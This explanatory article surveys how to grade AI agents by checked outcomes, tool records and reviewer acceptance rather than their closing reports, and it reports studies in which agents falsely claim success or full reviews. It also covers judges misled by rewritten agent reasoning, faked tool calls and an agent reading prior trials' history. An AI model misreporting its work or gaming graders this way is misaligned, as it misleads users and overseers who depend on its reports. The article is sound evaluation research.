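# Grading AI agents by verified outcomes and reviewer acceptance instead of their own explanations

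## What can be graded in an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a command line or the interface to a shop's order system. The software passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 with two such software packages on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The model solved 63.5% of them with one package and 34.9% with the other, so the score depends on both the model and the software.

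Companies use agents to repair code and answer customers, and an agent usually ends its work with a message describing what it did. Grading the agent means deciding from evidence whether it did what the user wanted. The closing message is the easiest evidence to get, but it is often wrong. An evaluator can also use the final state of the code or database, the log of the agent's actions, and the judgment of a person affected by the result.

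### Two example tasks

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides most of the terms evaluators need. Two invented cases illustrate these terms.

In the first example, a function in a Python library that turns text such as "2026-03-14" into a date crashes on an empty string. The library's maintainer gives the bug report to a coding agent. According to the report, the function should return None, Python's value for "nothing", when the string is empty, and otherwise behave as before. The agent edits the function and writes: "Fixed. The parser now accepts empty strings. I ran the full test suite and everything passes."

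In the second example, a customer has returned a kettle and asks a shop's support agent to refund the $80 it cost. The shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, confirm that the warehouse has the kettle, and only then refund the original card. The agent ends by saying, "I have refunded $80 to your card."

Each of these is a *task*, a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. The bug report qualifies only because it specifies what the function should return. Otherwise, one competent programmer might return None and another might raise a clear error, and a test written for one solution would reject the other even though both are sound. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict.

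One attempt at a task is a *trial*. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Some authors call it a trace or a trajectory. The tool calls and their results make up the *tool record*. The *outcome* is the state of the world when the trial ends, which here means the code in the repository or the rows in the shop's database. The *final report* is the agent's closing message, and the *chain of thought* is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers. The final report and the chain of thought together form the agent's explanation of its own work.

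The agent's report, the tool record and the outcome can disagree. If the refund tool returns an error and the refunds table has no new row, but the agent still reports success, the trial is a *false success*, meaning a failed trial in which the agent says it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a 686-dollar refund when the database has no record of one. The tool record can also mislead. If the refund tool returns "accepted" and the payment system then rejects the transfer, the agent's report matches everything the agent could see, but the customer hasn't received the money.

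The outcome can also be right and the record wrong, as when the 80 dollars reach the card but the transcript contains no identity check. A trial that reaches the required end state by breaking a rule or misinforming the user is a *corrupt success*, a term that Advani credits to Cao and colleagues. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in the scoring of *τ-bench*, their benchmark of simulated customer service. They compare the final database with the correct one and treat a match as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for success, since an agent can register a return that the customer never confirmed.

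The mismatch in the date parser example could also be milder. Suppose the patch is correct, but the tool record shows that the agent ran only one test file, not the full suite. The last sentence of its report is then an *overclaim*, a statement that the agent's own record contradicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to apply whether or not the delivered work is correct.

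### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who or what produces it | What it can prove | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The repository or database in which the agent worked | That the required end state exists, but not how the agent reached it | Someone must define the correct end state and write the check; each further trial is cheap |
| Tool record | The software that runs the agent | Which actions the agent took and what the tools returned, but not that the result is right | Logging costs almost nothing; reading long logs takes time |
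| Reviewer's decision | A responsible person, such as a maintainer or a support supervisor | That someone who answers for the result would use it | Skilled people's time, for every piece of work |
| Agent's explanation | The model under evaluation | Only what the agent claims | Nothing extra |

Setting up the outcome check takes more work than it might seem. Yao and colleagues had to word each task so that only one final database could be correct. To find ambiguous tasks, they ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never solved.

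*Reviewer acceptance* is a responsible person's decision to use the work. It covers qualities that nobody wrote a test for, such as whether a patch is readable, so it can differ from the test results. METR reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass the tests.

Unlike the other three, the explanation comes from the model being graded. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested such statements in a setting where they could check every one. Their models searched for a hidden word in Contexto, an online game that returns the exact rank of each guess by its closeness to the target. With each guess, a model gave a probability that it would land in the top 100 and a reason for it. One model gave an average probability of 47.7% and succeeded 10.0% of the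 time; for the other two the figures were 75.3% against 12.3%, and 67.9% against 7.3%. The search also passed each reason on to the model as context for later guesses. When the researchers replaced the reason with an unrelated one, with filler or with nothing, they detected no change in those guesses.

The same experiment gives some reason to read explanations anyway. In the model with the worst-calibrated confidence, a randomly chosen good guess had higher confidence than a randomly chosen bad one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The numbers do not carry over to a support desk, because these were small models forecasting results in a word game, not describing finished work. But an agent's statement there can probably still help an evaluator decide what to check first, even if it is a poor measure of success.

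In practice, evaluators use the explanation as a claim to check and a guide to where to look. For "I ran the full test suite", the evaluator looks for the test command in the tool record, and for "refunded $80 to your card", the evaluator checks one row of one table. Statements about reasons are harder to use. Smyth and colleagues separate the overclaim, which misreports actions, from the unfaithful chain of thought, which omits what actually drove an answer. The tool record can settle whether an agent overclaimed, but not whether its chain of thought was unfaithful, because the record has no entry for what drove the answer.

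### Programs, models and people as graders

A *grader* is whatever turns a trial into a score. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds, and most evaluations combine them.

The first kind of grader is a program. For the date parser, it calls the function with an empty string, checks that it returns None, and runs the library's existing tests. For the kettle, it checks the refunds table for one refund of 80 dollars to the right card. Anthropic describes such graders as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. But they can reject a valid answer in a form the programmer did not expect, and they lack the nuance for subjective questions. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published results, a grader with the reference answer 96.124991… marked 96.12 as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after fixes to this and other faults and a move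 to less restrictive agent software.

A *model judge* is a language model that grades an agent's work. It usually works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that it judges separately. The criteria in Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund are that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. A model judge is flexible, scales to many trials, and can grade open-ended tasks and free text. However, it can give different verdicts on the same trial, costs more than a program, and needs to be calibrated against human graders for accuracy. RAND, a policy research institute that compared methods of grading with rubrics, also lists bias and low robustness as weaknesses, particularly in specialised scientific fields. A judge can also do some checking itself. In a tutorial from Anthropic, the judge of a research brief opens every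 cited page and searches it for the quoted words before scoring the brief against a seven-item checklist.

People are the third kind of grader. Anthropic treats expert judgment as the gold standard for calibrating model judges, but human grading is slow and expensive, and large evaluations need more experts than most teams can find.

Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund uses a program to check that the database shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket, a model to judge the conversation, and a further check that the agent called the identity tool. The guide also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents find valid routes that designers did not foresee. The identity tool check is slightly at odds with that advice, but the two are compatible if the evaluator requires a step only where the task does. For example, the shop's policy requires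 an identity check before a refund, but the bug report doesn't require the coding agent to open files in a particular order.

A grader can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* passes a trial that did not accomplish the task, and a *false negative* fails a trial that did. A test that checks only that the date parser no longer crashes would pass a patch that returns today's date for an empty string. A test that looks for a helper function by name would fail a correct patch that names it differently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes how false negatives get into coding benchmarks. The tests come from real code changes and were written to validate one specific change, not to accept every correct solution. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an extreme case of false positives in τ-bench's airline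 tasks. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of them, because doing nothing counted as correct on the tasks that the designers had deliberately made impossible.

### One trial or many

An agent that handles a refund request correctly today may fail on the same request tomorrow. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their configurations ten times, and the share of tasks solved in a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A reported gain of two points may therefore be noise if each agent was run only once.

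Three measures describe repeated trials. *pass@1* is the probability that a single trial succeeds, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials of the same task succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has success probability p and the trials are independent, the three are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three trials, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping trials independent takes some care. Anthropic once found Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

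Nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, run n trials of a task, count the c successes, and compute

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all groups of k recorded trials in which every trial succeeded. Suppose the support agent gets the kettle refund right in 6 of 8 trials. Those eight trials contain C(8, 3) = 56 groups of three, of which C(6, 3) = 20 consist only of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, about 36%. The matching formula for pass@k, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Here it gives 100%, because only two trials failed and any group of three must include a success.

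Cubing the observed rate of 6/8 also gives 42%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky run of trials raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. Chen and colleagues show that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k is also biased. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, uses the shortcut and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2. The model completed 44 tasks in all 20 trials, so the formula above would give 8.7%.

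A task with no successes gets an estimate of zero for every k, but as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, the true probability need not be zero. In Anthropic's experience, when strong models fail a task in every one of many trials, the task is most often broken.

A benchmark averages these figures over its tasks, and the average of p^k is not the average success rate raised to the power k. If an agent always completes one task and completes another half the time, its pass@1 is 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or 56%, rather than 0.75^3, or 42%. On the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.31% and a pass^20 of 46.89%. If it had a 58% chance of completing every task, its pass^20 would have been close to zero, so it must complete nearly half the tasks almost every time and fail most of the others. Kimi-K3 showed the opposite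 pattern. It completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials, but its pass^20 was 17.60%.

Which measure to use depends on whether anyone can pick out the good attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples when the chooser already knows the tests. Going by Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, a maintainer who asks Devstral-2 for five patches, and has tests that reliably identify a working one, can expect a fix for 76.2% of the bugs, compared with 63.5% for a maintainer who takes the first patch. All five patches work for only 49.1% of the bugs, which is the pass^5 score. The gap is wider for the coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026), which score two to three times lower on pass^3 than on pass@3. The customer with the kettle has one conversation and can't choose among several attempts, so the shop should judge its support agent by pass^k.

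## How often agents misreport their own work

An agent may tell a customer "I have refunded $80 to your card" when it hasn't. Three studies from 2026 give rates of misleading reports between 3% and 80%, mostly because each study divides by a different total. One counts misleading reports among unfinished reviews, one among all the reports in a sample of coding sessions, and one among failed tasks.

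### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which a coding agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The agent audits a billing service, checks an infrastructure configuration, decides whether a payments service is ready for release, vets 240 mathematical proofs, or plans a software team's next two weeks from 519 documents. The tools work, no file is missing, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped the review. Eleven models did each task 20 times. A twelfth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused the three code tasks but did the other two 20 times each, for a total of 1,140 runs.

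A program works out from the tool results which files the agent read. A file counts as *touched* if a tool result contains a line found only in that file, even if a search printed the line and the agent never opened the file. Reading by subagents, the helpers to which an agent can hand part of its work, also counts, but a file name alone does not. The test is lenient because an agent that sees one such line gets credit for the whole file, so the study never calls a report false just because the agent skimmed. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

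Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In another 213 runs, the agent neither claimed a complete review nor mentioned the gap. After one release check, for example, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unread. Smyth and colleagues call both groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. In the remaining 152, the agent admitted that its review was partial.

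The explicit false claims, 52.8% of the incomplete runs, are the more certain part of that figure. Whether the silent runs count as misreporting depends more on what a reader would assume. An agent may sensibly cover part of a folder with targeted searches, and a search that finds nothing in a file prints no line from it, so the file counts as untouched even though the agent checked it for something. The runs were also sorted into groups by a model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers had it judge each run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of the runs, and most of its disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or just didn't mention the gap. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

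The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response action is switched off. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The misses came from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that reveal it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many were reviewing the proofs, where defects are hard to spot, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

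These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. A coding agent fixing a bug in one function has far less work to skip, so these rates may not apply to it.

### Reports from real coding sessions

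Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary work instead. They randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents in public repositories, and took one report from each. One author compared each report with the record that preceded it, and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

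A claim counts as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes. This definition is broader than Smyth and colleagues' because it includes unsupported claims, which can turn out to be true. The annotators could not settle some claims, and a report with no other doubtful claims stays in the total as one with no problem found. Yang and colleagues caution that the 37.2% figure applies to their sample and not to all coding sessions. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, and sessions whose results they abandoned may be missing.

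To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted these into four categories, with a few claims in more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request it was meant to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. |
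| Misreported observations | 13.3% | After adding four to-do files to the existing six, an agent reported that the number had risen from 6 to 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent explained a missing message by stating that the tool does not print it in dry-run mode. The user produced a dry run that contained the message. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health check it relied on had tested the previous version. |

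These shares cover only errors that users noticed and complained about. A wrong count is easy to notice, but users may not challenge a wrong explanation of why some code failed, so the true mix could be different. Most of the false statements in the examples were based on real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the healthy server did exist. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the evidence concerns the right branch or version, as well as whether the agent did the work.

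After a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time, which excludes time the user spent reading or typing. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases ran very long. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Some of that difference probably reflects annoyance at broken software, since the researchers did not match the two sets of messages for how well the work was going.

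### Failures that agents report as successes

Advani measures how many failed trials agents present as successes. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of the 9,876 trials in his main dataset, which comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. To label those failures, he searches the agent's closing message for phrases. "Successfully" or "has been" counts as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counts as an honest report of failure. Messages that match both lists or neither are labelled ambiguous. Human labels agreed with the phrase-based labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 messages, which excluded ambiguous ones.

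False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. By model, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in its false successes it tended to produce arguments that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani suggests that the telecom figure reflects the simulated customer's ability to check the system's state independently. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. A telecom customer whose phone still has no signal can object, and the agent must then keep trying or admit failure. If this explanation is right, a shop could reduce false successes by giving customers a way to verify what the agent tells them.

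The data do not establish it. Telecom is the only setting of its kind in the study, it contains just 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more than the customer's powers. A failed phone repair may lead naturally to a human technician, and the phrase patterns count a transfer as an honest failure. The patterns also include words such as "refund" and "reservation", which suit the other two settings better. This mismatch probably doesn't fully explain telecom's low share of false successes, because only 18% of telecom failures were ambiguous, and counting all of them as false successes would raise the share to only about 21%. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check, in several settings. Advani presents the idea as a hypothesis for that kind of study.

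The second benchmark, AppWorld, doesn't require interpreting the agent's wording. Its agents handle email, payments and shopping through simulated apps, and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Programs then test whether the apps are in the right state. Of the 1,879 failed trials with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two always write "success" when they finish. It also excludes 1,042 trials in which agents of the two included designs stopped without writing anything. Including those trials as failures would lower the share to about 49%. The models, which include GPT-4o, are old by the standards of 2026.

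### What each rate is a share of

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide a fourth count in *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents to order. They compared the builders' final reports with the record. In 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one, the builders claimed to have completed work that the record shows they had not. The record contradicted none of the reports in which builders admitted partial failure. The combined rate of about 15% is well below the 37.2% in the SWE-chat sample, as expected, because Wang and colleagues looked only for false claims of completion, while the SWE-chat annotators checked every claim about the work.

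The table puts the rates side by side, with some of them recalculated on a different total.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that deny or leave out a gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Same | Same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.2% |
| Advani, τ²-bench | False successes | 1,730 failed trials | 35.6% |
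| Same | Same | All 9,876 trials | 6.2% |
| Advani, AppWorld | False successes | 1,879 failed trials with a status | 75.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports with a contradicted claim of completion | 61 final reports | 14.8% |

The kettle customer needs to know what share of success messages are false, which none of these figures measures directly. As a rough estimate, if every successful trial in τ²-bench ended with a message of success, about 7% of such messages were false. In AppWorld, the two agent designs wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong in 71% of cases. How often the agents admit failure differs much less between the benchmarks. The larger reason for the gap is that the τ²-bench agents completed 82% of their tasks, whereas the older AppWorld agents failed far more often. To judge how far to trust a success message, an evaluator therefore needs the agent's success rate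 as well as its false success rate.

Measuring misleading reports as a share of all runs instead of incomplete reviews can even reverse a conclusion. In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six models on their five tasks, with subagents forbidden in 600 runs and required in another 600. With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. As a share of all runs, misleading reports therefore fell from 46% to about 30%. Requiring subagents would help a team that wants fewer misled users, but it would not help one that wants agents to admit gaps when their reviews are incomplete.

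### Misreports and lies

None of these measures can show whether an agent lied. Lying requires believing a statement is false and intending the listener to accept it. The studies compare an agent's statement with a log or a database, and the result is the same whether the agent was deceptive, careless or confused.

Some misreports look like confusion. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single proof with a faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the step in its correct form without marking the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar proof and wrote down what it expected to find.

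Training may also favour confident reports. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. If a grader reads the report but cannot check whether the work was done, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough for models to do all the work they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. OverclaimBench's results do not show which of these explanations is right. The cause matters to a developer who wants to change the behaviour, but an evaluator can mark a statement as false without knowing why the model made it.

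### The developers' own findings

Developers now test whether their models misreport their own work and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In one test in Anthropic's June 2026 card, a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to a consultancy's blog that relays the card's figures (Digital Applied, 2026).

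That is a large improvement, but in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 explicitly claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. The two evaluations probably demand different things. In a session with failing tests, the model only has to report failures it can already see. When an agent reviews 519 documents, no tool warns it about the files it never opened, so it has to keep track of them itself. Honesty about visible failures may therefore be a poor predictor of honesty about skipped work. Anthropic also concedes in its card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

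OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, and Smyth and colleagues note that it lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding traffic. According to Transformer's news article about the card, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the highest rate in OpenAI's chart of misbehaviour is about 0.25% of real coding tasks from the company's employees. This is not a rate of false reports, and it is a share of all tasks, including easy ones. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, even though OpenAI had by then tried training on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. Both figures can be right, since ordinary coding traffic contains few tasks like reviewing hundreds of files.

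### Grading the report separately

An evaluator can grade the accuracy of the report separately from the outcome, checking it claim by claim. One example is the version of the earlier date parser case in which the patch is correct but the agent ran only one test file.

| Claim in the report | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The parser now accepts empty strings" | The new code returns None for an empty string, and a test of that case passed | Supported |
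| "I ran the full test suite" | One test command, which names a single file | Contradicted |
| "Everything passes" | Passing results for that file and none for the others | Goes beyond the record |

The trial passes on outcome and fails on reporting. Even if the evaluator later runs the full suite and every test passes, the third verdict stands, because the agent had no basis for the claim when it made it. If the surviving record isn't enough to confirm or refute a claim, the verdict should be "undetermined", since logs are sometimes incomplete and a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent made something up.

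To match a claim to the record, an evaluator checks that the evidence concers the same thing as the claim. If an agent reports "deployed and healthy", the evaluator looks up which version the health check tested. If it reports "done", the evaluator checks the request to see where the work was supposed to end up. The record also has to come from software that the agent cannot alter. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues report that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts in that investigation showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

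If evaluators checked only the claims an agent makes, an agent could score well by saying as little as "I made some changes". The evaluator should therefore also list what the user asked for and check that the report discloses anything left undone. Yang and colleagues propose testing the scoring itself with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges so much that it denies real progress. All three should get the same task score, and the accurate one should get the highest reporting score.

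Reading every report this way is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that runs on GPT-6 Astra and uses their four categories as a guide. It takes a report and the record that precedes it, picks out the checkable claims, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. They compared it with a baseline in which the same model could search the same record but was asked only to find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the SWE-chat reports.

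FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (its precision). The baseline's recall was 59.7% and its precision was 78.8%. FaithDetector's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 88.9% for unfaithful claims and 97.2% for faithful ones. The average of those two scores, the *macro-F1*, was 93.06%, against 80.42% for the baseline. In one report that the baseline did not flag, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but FaithDetector detected that the code loads more entries only when the user presses a button.

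The tool still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and it can be too strict. For example, it flagged a statement that an installation command had created a file, because the agent never checked for the file, although the command normally creates it. The test also left out claims that the human annotators could not settle, which are likely to be the hardest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector, and they have not tested the detector outside public repositories. They recommend using it to support reviewers, and warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

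The reporting score should not turn a failure into a success. Suppose the refund tool returns an error. One agent tells the customer, "I have refunded $80 to your card", and another says, "The refund did not go through, so please contact the shop." Both trials fail on outcome because neither customer has the money. The second customer knows to follow up, but the first will wait for a payment that isn't coming. A grader that records only the outcome gives both agents zero, and one that relies on the closing message scores the first agent higher.

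The simplest remedy is to publish two numbers, the share of tasks completed and the share of reports that are accurate. A team that needs a single ranking can sort trials by outcome first, then use the accuracy of the report to break ties. A failure that the agent admits then ranks above a failure reported as a success, but below any completed task, so an agent that skips the work and says so can't outrank one that does it. This ordering also places a completed refund with a false statement above an honestly reported failure. The shop may reasonably decide that some false statements, such as a claim to have verified the customer's identity, fail the whole trial.

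## What a model judge should be shown

A model judge can use only what the evaluator puts in its prompt. For the kettle refund, that could be the row in the refunds table, the tool record, the chain of thought, the closing message, or some combination. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that general-purpose judges usually get the user's request and the answer, and that standard templates don't include the agent's policy or its tool calls.

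In one set of experiments, what the judge saw mattered more than which model did the judging. One test used claims that a judge should check against source documents. The metric was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims the judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The worst of three judges scored 0.775 with the source, higher than the best judge's 0.587 without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

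### Rewriting only the reasoning

Adding the agent's reasoning to the judge's prompt can make verdicts worse. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), by researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, tests this with 800 trials in which agents used websites for tasks such as booking rooms or looking for products. Each trial's record contains the agent's thoughts, its actions and screenshots of the pages. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the thoughts but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models then judged the original and rewritten records.

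One task asked for a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on March 30. The agent clicked March 31. Its original thought was that it needed to select March 30, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked the trial a failure. In the rewritten thought, the agent claimed that it had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini then marked the trial a success, although the click was the same.

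The researchers report the change in the false positive rate, the share of failed trials that a judge passes. They also report the *judgment flip rate*, the probability that a judge passes the rewritten version of a failed trial, given that it failed the original:

flip rate = P(success on the rewritten record | failure on the original record)

When the agent's thoughts were rewritten to include false progress, GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from about 29% to about 56%, and its flip rate was 41.8%. The flip rate is higher than the 27-point rise because it covers only the failures that GPT-4o had caught before the rewrite.

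Invented progress, such as search results that never appeared, raised the false positive rate the most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and another judge, GLM-4.1V. Confident wording that added no new claims raised rates by 5 to 10 points. Thoughts that blamed imaginary faults in the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 7.8 points. Invented progress still raised GPT-4o's rate by 17.5 points when text captions replaced the screenshots, so poor reading of images doesn't fully explain the problem.

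The researchers then tried several defences. Warning the judge in the prompt not to blindly trust the agent's thoughts cut GPT-4o's rise from 27 points to 18, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 7.5 to 3. Having the judge list the key requirements and check each one helped some judges, but less consistently. Taking a majority vote over 32 judgments instead of 4 reduced GPT-4o's rise by only about a tenth.

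Deleting the thoughts removes this route to manipulation, but it also lowered the share of successful trials that o4-mini passed by about 13 percentage points. The researchers think judges misread some actions without the reasoning around them. They conclude that the defences mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at telling real progress from fake.

The rewriting was deliberate, so these figures measure how easily text can mislead a judge, not how often agents write such text. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier. Models with stronger visual reasoning, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were harder to fool, so a 2026 model might do better. More recent studies mostly vary the evidence given to judges and don't show whether rewritten reasoning misleads current models.

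### Removing the agent's words

Persuasive text is not the only problem, so hiding it from the judge may not be enough. Advani tested this on 295 trials from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark he also used to count false successes. Five judges assessed whether the agent had completed each task and gave a confidence level. He converted each answer into a suspicion score, so "completed" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1, and "not completed" with confidence 0.9 stayed at 0.9.

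He summarised the scores using *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the false success higher gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm.

The table gives the results for two of the five judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.640 was the highest score of any judge under any condition.

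| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 |
| Transcript without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| Full transcript and a checklist of completion criteria | 0.494 | 0.576 |
| User requests and tool outputs only | 0.545 | 0.605 |
| Full transcript, with an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| Transcript and the benchmark's own task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 |

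The agent's wording affected the judges. Three of them rated trials 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete when the agent confidently claimed completion than when it admitted failure. But with all the agent's text removed, Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.605. The sample had about 100 trials of each kind, so differences of a few hundredths between conditions could be due to chance.

Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it, since even the full task specification didn't help. That is plausible when the transcript contains a failed call or lacks a necessary one. But the specification only describes what the database should contain, and none of his conditions showed the judges its actual contents. Removing the agent's explanation eliminates one source of bias but doesn't show the judge the end state. In the earlier example, the refund tool returned "accepted"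 but the transfer was rejected, so a judge that saw only the tool record would still mark the trial as passed.

Advani also ran judges on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.537, but this is weaker evidence because he compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted. All the trials in both groups were failures, so a judge that correctly failed every trial with equal confidence would score 0.5.

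A much simpler classifier did better than the model judges on the τ²-bench trials. Advani trained it on word patterns in labelled trials, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag a tenth of the trials, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost accuracy when he moved it between airline and retail tasks. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style also changed the result in roughly 20 to 25% of cases, for both classifiers and judges.

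### Adding the steps and the end state

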